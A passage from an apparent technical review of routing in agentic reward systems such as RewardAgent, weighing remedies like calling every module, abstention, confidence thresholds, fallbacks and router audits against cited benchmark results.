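Lù and colleagues warn that switching from direct judging to tools changes the whole harness, including how the system manages the model's context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools. With the same prompt and cases, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in the Codex harness, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 scored 77.2% in OpenCode, still well above its score from judging directly.

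AgentHorizon has no router or reward, but its results apply to routing. Sending every case with hidden evidence to a tool-using judge would gain 12 points with GPT-5.5 but lose 7 with Qwen 3.6 27B. RewardAgent's router prompt describes only when each check applies, not how reliable each module is, so a developer who replaces the language model behind a module may also have to change when the router calls it.

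Weak checkers can do harm in training too. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, models trained on an LLM judge's verdicts did worse than those trained on the simple rule in all four cases. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6 to 8.7, below where it started.

### Remedies and their evidence

Calling every module on every prompt would eliminate missed checks but add every needless one. In the example of the swallows, the two checks would cancel out and the six-line poem would win by 1.55 to 1.50. The story about the secret climber would lose as before. Peng and colleagues did not test this policy, but their oracle results count against it, since a single suitable module beat whatever mixture the router had chosen. The policy makes more sense for constraint code, which takes little compute and usually gives both responses the same score when there is nothing to test. A developer could run it every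 time and route only the fact search.

A module could also be allowed to abstain, which would move part of the routing decision to after the system has seen the responses. RewardAgent already has a rudimentary form of this, since the constraint module may find no constraints and the factuality module may find no contradictions. To handle the story, the factuality module's scoring prompt would need to include the instruction and allow the answer that accuracy does not apply. An abstention would have to cover both responses, because a response with no score would otherwise look like one that failed. Peng and colleagues did not try this either. Cai and colleagues tested a loosely related idea, appeals, in which a second verifier can overturn the first one's rejection. Without the forward correction, appeals lowered the average score of three of the four models, which is a reason for caution.

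Confidence thresholds would replace the router's yes or no with a probability. Let p be the probability that a module applies, b the accuracy gained by calling it when it does, and c the accuracy lost by calling it when it does not. Calling the module pays off when p·b exceeds (1 − p)·c, which means when

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

For the constraint module, b is roughly 18.5 points, which is RewardAgent's lead over ArmoRM on the hard IFBench pairs. If a needless call lowers the score by 5 points (c = 5), the router should call the module whenever p is above 0.21. If c is 40, the threshold rises to 0.68. Setting the threshold sensibly requires measuring c on test prompts that need no check.

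The probability must also be reliable. Xu et al. found confidence useful for choosing which cases to send to a stronger judge, but EAVer's labels were less accurate at medium confidence than at low confidence, so a confidence threshold would work badly for them.

When the router selects no module, the system can fall back on the preference score, as RewardAgent does. This is reasonable for a poem but not when the router has missed a needed fact check, because RewardAgent's preference model, ArmoRM, does worse than chance on the hard RM-Bench comparisons. A stronger fallback, such as DeepSeek-R1 judging without tools, would make each missed check less harmful, but it would take far more computation per judgment, which matters if the fallback handles most prompts.

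Auditing the router on labelled prompts has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from an easier problem. Raj and colleagues' system picks a verifier by comparing a task's first request with a few examples of each type of task. They tested it with 200 random sets of examples, each time on tasks outside the set. With five examples per type, it chose the right verifier for 98.0% of software tasks, 99.0% of τ²-bench tasks, and 93.6% and 97.4% of tasks in two versions of a command-line benchmark. With one example per type, accuracy on the command-line tasks fell to 76%, which a developer might not have noticed without an audit.

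Each of those tasks needs exactly one verifier, and a request to fix a program is easy to tell from a request to change a flight. RewardAgent's router has to decide separately whether to run each of two checks, and often neither is needed. An audit of it would need prompts labelled by hand with the checks they require, including a good share of requests for stories, poems and opinions. The audit should count missed and needless checks separately, since a single accuracy figure wouldn't show how many of each there were. A few hundred prompts are enough to find a serious problem. If the router errs on 5% of 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

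Cai and colleagues' method of estimating false rejections suggests a way to continue the audit during training. The system could run a module on a random 10% of the prompts for which the router skipped it and record how often the result would have changed the winner. Suppose the router skips the fact search on 400 prompts, the system runs it on 40 of them, and the winner changes on six. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 60 affected prompts. Someone would then have to read the six cases, because a changed winner may mean that the router skipped a necessary check or that it correctly skipped a search on a piece of fiction.
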